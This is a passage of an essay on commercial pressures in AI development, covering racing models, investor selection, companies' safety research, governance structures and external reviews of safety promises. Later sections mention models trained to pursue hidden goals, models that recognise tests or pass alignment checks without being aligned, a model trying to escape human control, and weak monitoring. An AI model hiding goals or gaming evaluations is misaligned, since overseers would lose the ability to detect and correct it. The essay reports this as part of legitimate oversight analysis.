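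In the table, safety falls slightly, but profits change a lot. The generalist earns about 30 percent more and the specialist almost nothing. A frontier developer could therefore profit from a weak rule that applied only to its customers. Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others asked the European Union to regulate downstream companies instead of the developers of general-purpose models. The companies may have believed that risk depends on how people use a model, but the analysis by Laufer and colleagues shows what they stood to gain. The Laufer analysis gives no similar grounds for objecting to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which regulate the developers.

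The last row shows that stricter rules for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. A promise between them wouldn't achieve this, because the specialist would gain by breaking it. If the generalist contributed 0.5, the specialist could stop at a final safety level of 0.75 and earn about 0.31 instead of 0.25. The generalist would then earn only 0.125, less than with no agreement at all, so it wouldn't trust the promise. A law lets each company rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. The explanation doesn't require companies to want to harm rivals or to care about the public.

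The model leaves out a lot. It has only one generalist, so the specialist can't switch to a developer with a safer AI model. The regulator can measure safety exactly and always enforces the rule, which no AI regulator can do yet. The simple version also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If they don't, neither company has any reason to add safety until a law requires it, so there is no voluntary safety work for a weak rule to undermine.

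## Why commercial aims may prevail, and what resists them

A developer's leaders can still pay for a precaution that customers don't value if they think it is right. Four arguments suggest that commercial aims tend to prevail over such good intentions, even when everyone at the company is honest.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Frontier models cost so much that developers depend on investors and computing suppliers. These backers want the largest return they can get, and they can take their money or chips elsewhere. | Only companies that put profit first stay at the frontier. |
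| Racing | Precautions take time. Whoever finishes first gets most of the reward. No company can be sure that its rivals will be careful. | Each company takes fewer precautions than it would if it had no rivals. |
| Measurement | Staff do more of the work that managers notice and reward. Managers notice a launch more easily than an accident that never happened. | Staff neglect careful checking even when it is worth more. |
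| Self-censorship | Staff know which findings would suit the company. The company controls their pay, shares and promotion. | Staff drop or soften awkward findings without anyone telling them to. |

### Selection by investors and suppliers

Suppose one developer refuses to release a model that cost its backers $10 billion, while another releases a similar model and makes a large profit. The second developer can more easily pay for its next model. After this happens a few times, the cautious developer has fallen behind, and the developers left at the frontier all put profit first, even though nobody changed their mind about safety.

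OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed how much power backers can have. A nonprofit board whose duty was to humanity, not to investors, dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without staff and computers. The episode doesn't clearly show that profit prevailed over safety, because the board accused Altman of a lack of candour and never said publicly that a particular product was dangerous.

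Developers' bills have since grown much larger. Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 share prospectus that it would spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At full capacity the SpaceXAI agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion. Bills this large make it hard for a company to withdraw its best model for half a year.

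But a company can satisfy its backers without making as much money as possible. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that markets eliminate firms that lose money, so a firm can survive while earning less than it could. Anthropic seems to have some room to do this. It had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, as thezvi notes. Google and Amazon, which both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing, hold non-voting shares. They could still be difficult about future computing contracts, though each would be giving up a very large customer.

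The selection argument is therefore much more convincing when applied to precautions that would make a company fall behind the frontier than to a filter that costs 1 percent of revenue.

### Racing

How much a company can give up also depends on its rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A disaster is equally bad for everyone.

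The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If two teams know each other's capability, the leader ends up choosing

safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to the maximum of 1.

Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, its rival could win by choosing anything below 0.1, and would do so because it prefers a small chance of winning safely to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.2, where the rival can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. This leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4, and if it were 0.2, the leader would take every precaution.

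Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. Surprisingly, so can more information about capabilities, since a team that knows a rival is close behind knows exactly how much safety it has to give up. Enmity could also come from concern about safety. A company that believes it is the most responsible developer will think a rival's victory especially dangerous, and may cut its own precautions to prevent it.

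The model exaggerates some of the pressure. It has a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release models every few weeks and share the market. In the model, a disaster hurts every team equally, but after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI. A company that expects to pay for its own accidents has a reason to be careful even when its rivals aren't. OpenAI also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns while its competitors kept releasing models.

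Still, people inside the companies describe something like a race. Mark Chen said OpenAI's faster training left less time before each release. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI, and it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Waiting for everyone else is also a convenient excuse for not slowing down, but these employees had little to gain from signing unless they thought their companies couldn't slow down on their own.

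### Credit for work that managers can see

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis of the measurement problem in 1991. They considered an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them well. If the employer pays a big bonus for the measurable task, the worker neglects the other. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test scores may end up with higher scores but less curious pupils.

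A hypothetical safety researcher spends each day either helping with a launch or checking a model in depth. A day of launch support does 1 unit of good and earns 1 unit of credit. A day of deep checking prevents 3 units of harm, but managers notice only one time in ten, so it earns 0.3 units of credit on average.

| How the researcher spends 20 days | Good done | Credit earned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days of launch support | 20 | 20 |
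| 10 days of each | 40 | 13 |
| 20 days of deep checking | 60 | 6 |

A researcher who wants a promotion will spend all 20 days on launch support, even if the manager sincerely wants deep checks. The company will then lose two-thirds of the good that researcher could have done.

The company could fix this by noticing more of the harm that checking prevents. In this example it would have to notice more than one time in three. It could instead give over three times as much credit for each problem it does notice, but that would tempt staff to exaggerate small problems. Holmström and Milgrom themselves suggested weakening the bonuses or giving the two jobs to different people. The second is a good argument for a separate group of testers whose only work is deep checking.

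Many safety researchers presumably also care about preventing harm whether or not they get credit. With the numbers above, a researcher who cares slightly more than a third as much about preventing harm as about getting credit will choose deep checking. This makes hiring important and suggests that a company with a poor bonus system could still do quite well if it kept the right people.

A government laboratory could also reward visible work over thorough checks, but the problem is probably worse in a company that sells products, because a launch has a date and revenue attached. There is little public evidence about how frontier developers reward thorough checks, so the argument rests mainly on what happens in other jobs.

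### Self-censorship

An economist at an AI company can guess, without being told, that a paper on job losses will be unwelcome. The economist may choose another subject, or finish the study and write a milder summary. If enough people do this, the company's research can become one-sided without anyone ordering it.

Self-censorship is hard to test because a study that nobody started leaves no trace. Tom Cunningham's complaint about OpenAI's economists is consistent with self-censorship, but it could also reflect ordinary disagreement about priorities. If nobody complains, staff may feel free or they may be afraid. A register that listed each study when it began would at least reveal the ones that staff later abandoned. Medical researchers register clinical trials partly for this reason.

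Some OpenAI researchers are willing to displease their bosses. In 2026 the alignment researchers Jason Wolfe and Julie Steele each gave $5,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC opposed to the one that OpenAI's president was funding, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026). Wolfe also said publicly that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the other super PAC. However, OpenAI had told staff they were free to take part in politics as private individuals. An unwelcome research result, by contrast, belongs to the company, and the researcher may need permission to publish it.

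Policy staff are probably more likely to censor themselves than technical researchers. An engineer whose method works can demonstrate it, and can probably find another job quickly. Someone who writes policy proposals depends more on the employer's opinion, and the employer has a direct interest in which proposals succeed.

### What companies publish about safety

People who accept the selection argument sometimes exempt technical safety research from it. Companies want models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them, so commercial and safety goals should coincide in this area. Two studies of published papers test this idea.

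*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. The search covered the companies' websites and a large preprint archive. It found 80 papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 that were on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. The review sorts these papers by main subject.

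The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways of training models on human feedback. Another 19 were about interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. Ten were about robustness, or how well a model copes with unusual inputs or attacks, and nine were about safety evaluations. Only one involved "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the problem. The search found no papers specifically about dangers from several AI systems interacting, or about controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust.

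Delaney and colleagues then asked how much each research subject would help a company's reputation, regulatory compliance and products. Human feedback did well on all three. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Model organisms did badly because building a deceptive model may alarm the public, encourage regulation and create evidence that the company knew about a danger. Research that stops models from seeking power could also make them less useful as independent agents, which many customers want to buy.

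The pattern supports the idea that companies do more safety research when it helps the business, but there are exceptions. Customers would pay for a truthful chatbot, yet only three papers were mainly about honesty. Interpretability had less obvious commercial value but was the second-largest subject. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's history and values more than general business incentives. This is weak evidence against the view that all frontier developers end up behaving alike.

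The study is now mainly of historical interest. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to gain little more reason to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or entirely new designs that would be safer from the start. Anthropic did more than this suggests, at least on model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had other teams try to find it. The study's count also left out research that companies kept private. This omission matters most for robustness, because publishing a defence can help attackers get around it.

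In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much larger collection of papers and a broader definition. They gathered papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of a stated 9,439 generative AI papers as safety and reliability research. The stated total seems to add the 1,178 to another count of 8,261, so it may include the safety papers twice. For most comparisons, they credited each institution only with its share of a paper's authors, which left 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

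About 16 percent of the companies' papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent for the universities. This is evidence that business pressure does not drive out safety research altogether. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and on testing them, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to problems that appear once people are using a model. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers contained them. The table shows their counts per thousand papers.

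| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their total output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. Commercial incentives could explain this, because a customer who gets a wrong answer complains to the developer, while someone who reads a stranger's AI-written propaganda usually can't. But companies studied flattery and persuasion at about the same rate as universities, which had no chatbot to sell, so protecting products can't be the only reason so few people studied these topics.

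The companies look worse because they can see how people use their models and outsiders mostly can't, so one would expect them to publish more than universities about problems in use. Strauss and colleagues think the companies have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet, and also blame a philosophy that focuses on the possibility of very capable models causing catastrophe. The second explanation isn't commercial, and the paper counts can't separate it from the first.

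The keyword search was also crude. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the financial ones counted as safety and reliability research, so many of the papers were probably about using AI in a hospital or bank. Companies may also have unpublished research on these subjects. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it had become more secretive for competitive reasons.

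The exemption for technical research is thus partly right. Companies do a lot of technical safety work, and some of it helps everyone. But business interests seem to influence which dangers the companies study, and other researchers tend to follow. The companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for papers from universities.

### Pressure from customers and staff

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that making AI safe therefore also helps Anthropic sell it. This gives companies a reason to resist shortcuts that would hurt their customers.

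Staff can demand precautions that customers don't, because staff are hard to replace and earn their employers a lot of money. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, according to its prospectus. If a reputation for carelessness drives away good researchers, even a purely commercial company should want to avoid it.

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he soon joined Anthropic in a role that sounded almost identical. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work as its models became more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Other safety researchers left that year,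 including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had called the race to build artificial general intelligence "reckless". OpenAI told Fortune that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial.

The departures embarrassed OpenAI and made recruiting easier for a rival with a better reputation for safety. They also removed some of the people most likely to object to the next decision. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team instead of replacing its leaders. A researcher who leaves may therefore make the old employer less safe, while making the industry somewhat safer if they do better work elsewhere.

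Internal protest had a clearer result in 2026. The super PAC Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million, and they gave $25 million in 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI employees pressed global affairs chief Chris Lehane about the company's links to the group. An employee told Transformer that the meeting was tense (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

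On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a public statement on the subject, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an account based on internal messages. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had never given money to a super PAC and that employees who gave were speaking for themselves. About ten days later Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the group becoming such a distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the message, which The New York Times had obtained.

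Staff pressure was probably a major reason for the decision, since Brockman mentioned the effect on people at the company, but there may have been others. The second donation, which the group had expected in the first quarter, was already late when employees confronted Lehane. Brockman had also said in May that he didn't agree with everything the group spent money on. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in saying so.

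The protest cost Leading the Future $25 million. It did not stop the group, which received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Stan notes. By the end of June, the main Leading the Future super PAC had raised nearly $76 million, about a hundred times what the Guardrails Alliance had. In July, some OpenAI staff promised Guardrails more than $200,000 in total, a lot for individuals but not enough to narrow the gap much.

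It is also unclear how far the June statement separated OpenAI from the super PAC, Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, who runs the group's nonprofit arm, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and later said that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI had funded the operation, and OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted only when the group was starting.

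Employees don't always use their power to slow a company down. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to restore the chief executive the board had dismissed. Many of them also own shares, so they have the same reason as outside investors to want a successful launch. Staff pressure depends on what the staff believe, which a company can change over time by hiring different people.

### Boards, trusts and public benefit status

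The directors of an ordinary company usually have to accept a very generous takeover offer. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, which was so high that the directors had little choice even if they thought Musk would run the site badly. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated benefit to society. This gives them a legal reason to refuse such an offer.

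This status allows directors to be careful but puts little pressure on them to be. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, members of the public can't sue the directors for striking the balance badly. Only shareholders can, and at a listed company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shareholders seldom sue directors for giving too much weight to profit. Benefit to humanity is also very hard to measure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely think that whatever they are building is good for humanity.

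Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees don't profit from the company's shares. The trust elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, in a vote that Anthropic's founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee has to agree, and the founders will probably control that committee.

If the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release and the founders want to release it, the trustees can't stop the launch themselves. They can replace their three directors with people who will vote against it, but they still need a fourth vote, and the founders have a say in who holds the seventh seat. Gadinis, quoted by Boston 25 News, thinks the trust may be unable to remove a majority of the board. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

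Ordinary shareholders are in an even weaker position. Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to vote a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore outvote everyone who buys shares on the stock market. This protects the company fairly well against investors who want it to cut its safety spending, which weakens the selection argument a bit, but it doesn't help if the founders themselves become less careful.

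The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. This makes greed a less likely motive, but they may still want their shares to be worth as much as possible so that they can give more to good causes.

Anthropic told investors that its mission and its profits may conflict. Its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to an early copy of the prospectus quoted by The Straits Times. In the published version, Anthropic also warned that it might not achieve its purpose of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

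Neither warning is strong evidence of what Anthropic will do, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The first could still be useful, because shareholders who read that Anthropic might sacrifice profit will find it harder to claim that it misled them if it delays a model. But Anthropic also described frontier capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", suggesting that it would seldom have to choose between them. thezvi thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

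Gadinis expects that being public will make Anthropic more open, since investors will keep asking questions and the company will want their trust. But investors will get a revenue figure every three months and no comparable figure for accidents that careful checking prevented, so the executives who answer to them may face the same temptation as the researcher choosing between launch support and deep checks.

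## Checking companies against their safety promises

Outsiders can compare what an AI developer does with what it promised, though they can't count the accidents that its careful checking prevented. Academics, nonprofits and journalists have all tried such comparisons, and their verdicts on the same company can differ widely, partly because they ask different questions.

### Four questions about one promise

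Checking a company against its safety promises means asking whether it promised something definite, whether it disclosed what it did, whether it kept the promise, and whether it would have done the same thing without the promise.

Anthropic and the other signatories of the White House Accord promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is fairly definite, and a company can disclose that it complied by naming the auditor. Whether the company kept the promise in any useful sense depends on what the auditor gets to see.

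It is harder to tell whether the Accord changed anything. On 12 September, 17 days before the Accord, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR had already been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year. If Anthropic has an auditor on 31 December, the Accord will have had little to do with it. An auditor at a company that had never let outsiders in would be much better evidence that the Accord had an effect.

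Counting broken promises makes companies that make specific promises look worse than companies that make vague ones, because a vague promise is harder to prove broken. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety protections before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that part of that definition was missing when the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in 2025. Anthropic answered that a later revision had replaced the promise. If Anthropic had promised only to take "appropriate measures", a reporter could not have caught it breaking the promise.

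### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most thorough check of a set of voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments brokered by the Biden administration. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered red-teaming, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-made audio and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

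The White House's three-page document did not specify what would count as keeping any of the eight commitments, so the researchers used its wording to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They made 480 decisions, one for each company on each indicator, based on evidence the company had published by the end of 2024.

The commitment on model weights was divided into three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it lets only staff who need the weights access them. For each indicator, two researchers separately looked for a relevant company document and recorded a quotation to support their decision. The company got one point if the document was good enough and zero if it wasn't or if they found nothing. All the researchers discussed any disagreement.

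Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each got two of the three points. Eleven companies got none, and the published scores imply that Google and Amazon got one each. The total was 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17 percent, the lowest for any of the eight commitments.

| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
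| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average | 53% |

A zero in this study may only mean that the company disclosed nothing. The signatories had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company could protect its model weights very well and still score zero because it hadn't said how. It might have a good reason for keeping quiet, because a detailed description of a security system helps thieves. Some signatories also largely don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that the others could safely have published something.

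The companies averaged only 34 percent on rewards for reporting flaws, and half scored zero. A company has little reason to keep such a reward secret, because nobody will respond to an offer they haven't heard of. A zero here therefore probably means that the company wasn't doing much, while silence on some other subjects is weaker evidence of inaction.

High scores can mislead too. The best average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-made audio and images, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other actions undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual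 exploitation.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is uncertain because it came down to a single indicator, and the two scorers had initially disagreed on about a quarter of all 480 decisions. Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, matters more than twice as much as protecting model weights, with three. A company could publish nothing about protecting its weights and still score 90 percent. OpenAI came first without getting the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection got.

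The study is weakest as evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, but a company selling a model would do that anyway. The researchers' automated search covered actions since the start of 2023, several months before the first companies signed, so some of the conduct they credited may predate the commitments. The July 2023 signatories scored 69 percent on average and the September group 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean those companies had partly promised to do what they were already doing.

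A stronger study would score companies before and after they signed, along with similar companies that never did. Suppose the signatories' scores rose from 40 to 60 percent while the others' rose from 40 to 55. The promise could then explain about 5 of the 20 points. Nobody can do this well for the 2023 promises, because most of the leading American developers signed. Future commitments could be easier to assess. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a promise, companies publish a report on what they did about each part and whether the promise changed what they did.

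### Rating the plans

Other groups have rated companies against their own standards rather than commitments the companies had signed. Two nonprofits published ratings of this kind on the same day in July 2025. The French nonprofit SaferAI assessed developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, such as whether the company tests its models with third parties and discloses how often it evaluates them. A score of 0 percent meant that the framework didn't mention the criterion, and 100 percent meant exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The California-based Future of Life Institute gave letter grades for how well companies identified and prepared for catastrophic risks.

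Anthropic received the highest rating from both SaferAI (35 out of 100) and the Future of Life Institute (C+), Semafor reported in *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). The institute said that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems.

Anthropic scored 80 percent on the White House commitments but 35 percent in SaferAI's ratings. The scores differ because the first assessment used yes-or-no indicators, which give full credit for anything that meets a minimum standard, while SaferAI reserved full credit for excellent work. Neither score is the percentage of promises that Anthropic kept. The lower one mostly means that SaferAI thought the company should have promised more.

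The choice of criteria can also change how the companies rank. Google finished ten points above Meta in the study of the White House commitments, but SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind in July 2025. Some of this may reflect real progress at Meta between the two studies, since Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's previous round, in October 2024. But SaferAI graded frameworks, so a company could raise its score by writing a better one without changing what its engineers did. Google DeepMind objected that the rating left out some of its safety work. That objection is fair if the score is treated as a measure of how safe the company is, but weaker if it is treated as a grade for a document.

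Graders who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which company is ahead. For example, one developer might score 80 for its plan and 40 for its practice, while another scores 50 and 60. The first leads by 60 to 55 if plan and practice count equally, but the second leads by 57 to 52 if practice counts for 70 percent of the total.

Ratings like these are useful for checking whether a company has made specific promises and how much it discloses, but much less useful for judging how it acts. The July 2025 scores are also too old for ranking the companies now, because developers have since revised their frameworks and models several times.

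### A safeguard that was partly switched off

Anthropic has filters called classifiers that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and had about 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

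Anyone who graded Anthropic's public documents during those eleven months would probably have given it credit for the filters, even though its practice did not fully match its policy. This was less serious than switching off the filters for every customer, but 50,000 is a lot of people to trust with an unfiltered model.

The public knows about this because Anthropic disclosed it in an August 2026 risk report. If critics treat the disclosure as proof that Anthropic is worse than a rival that published nothing, companies will have a good reason to publish less. An auditor with access to the right records could have found the gap without the company's disclosure.

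### What METR saw at Anthropic

A risk report gives a company's argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with varying access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. This assessment became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

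In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research, but it disagreed with Anthropic's argument for this conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, a possibility Anthropic had not addressed in its argument.

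METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. A company's conclusion about a risk can therefore be correct even when its report does not adequately support it.

METR published a similar verdict on 20 October about a different danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for "low" on several grounds, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards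 would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but that review isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

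Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models in July had been low. But they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

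This agreement is much less comforting than it first appears. Models keep getting more capable, and if a model is safe mostly because it can't do much harm, its developer needs a new safety argument for the next one. The review also shows what inside access can add, because people who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring. However, the reviewers still relied on Anthropic's account of its own work. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but they could not inspect the systems to check whether the account was true.

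METR went further in a separate assessment published on 5 November. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and thought that much of the increase came from AI helping to build AI. METR warned that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

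METR also used this evidence to review what Anthropic had written in August about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This review comes closer than the October one to checking conduct against a promise, because crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger action. However, Anthropic sets the threshold itself and had updated it since its previous risk report.

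### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the November assessment, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, but not what it was.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger. Both reasons are plausible, and both favor redaction, so an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic would have published if only one had applied.

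Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about this risk are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them. Cotra would rather have outside investigators behave like scientists, testing their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

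Published evidence would also let other people judge the reviewers. If a reviewer announces only that a company's risk is low, nobody can tell a rigorous reviewer from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that there are limits to what reviewers can publish. For example, when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it published its methods but not the prompts or code it used.

This is a good objection to auditing a claim such as "severe misalignment is very unlikely", but a weaker one to auditing ordinary operations. A company could easily make a precise claim that its biological weapons filter runs on all its traffic, and an auditor could check that claim without any new science.

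### How much an audit can assure

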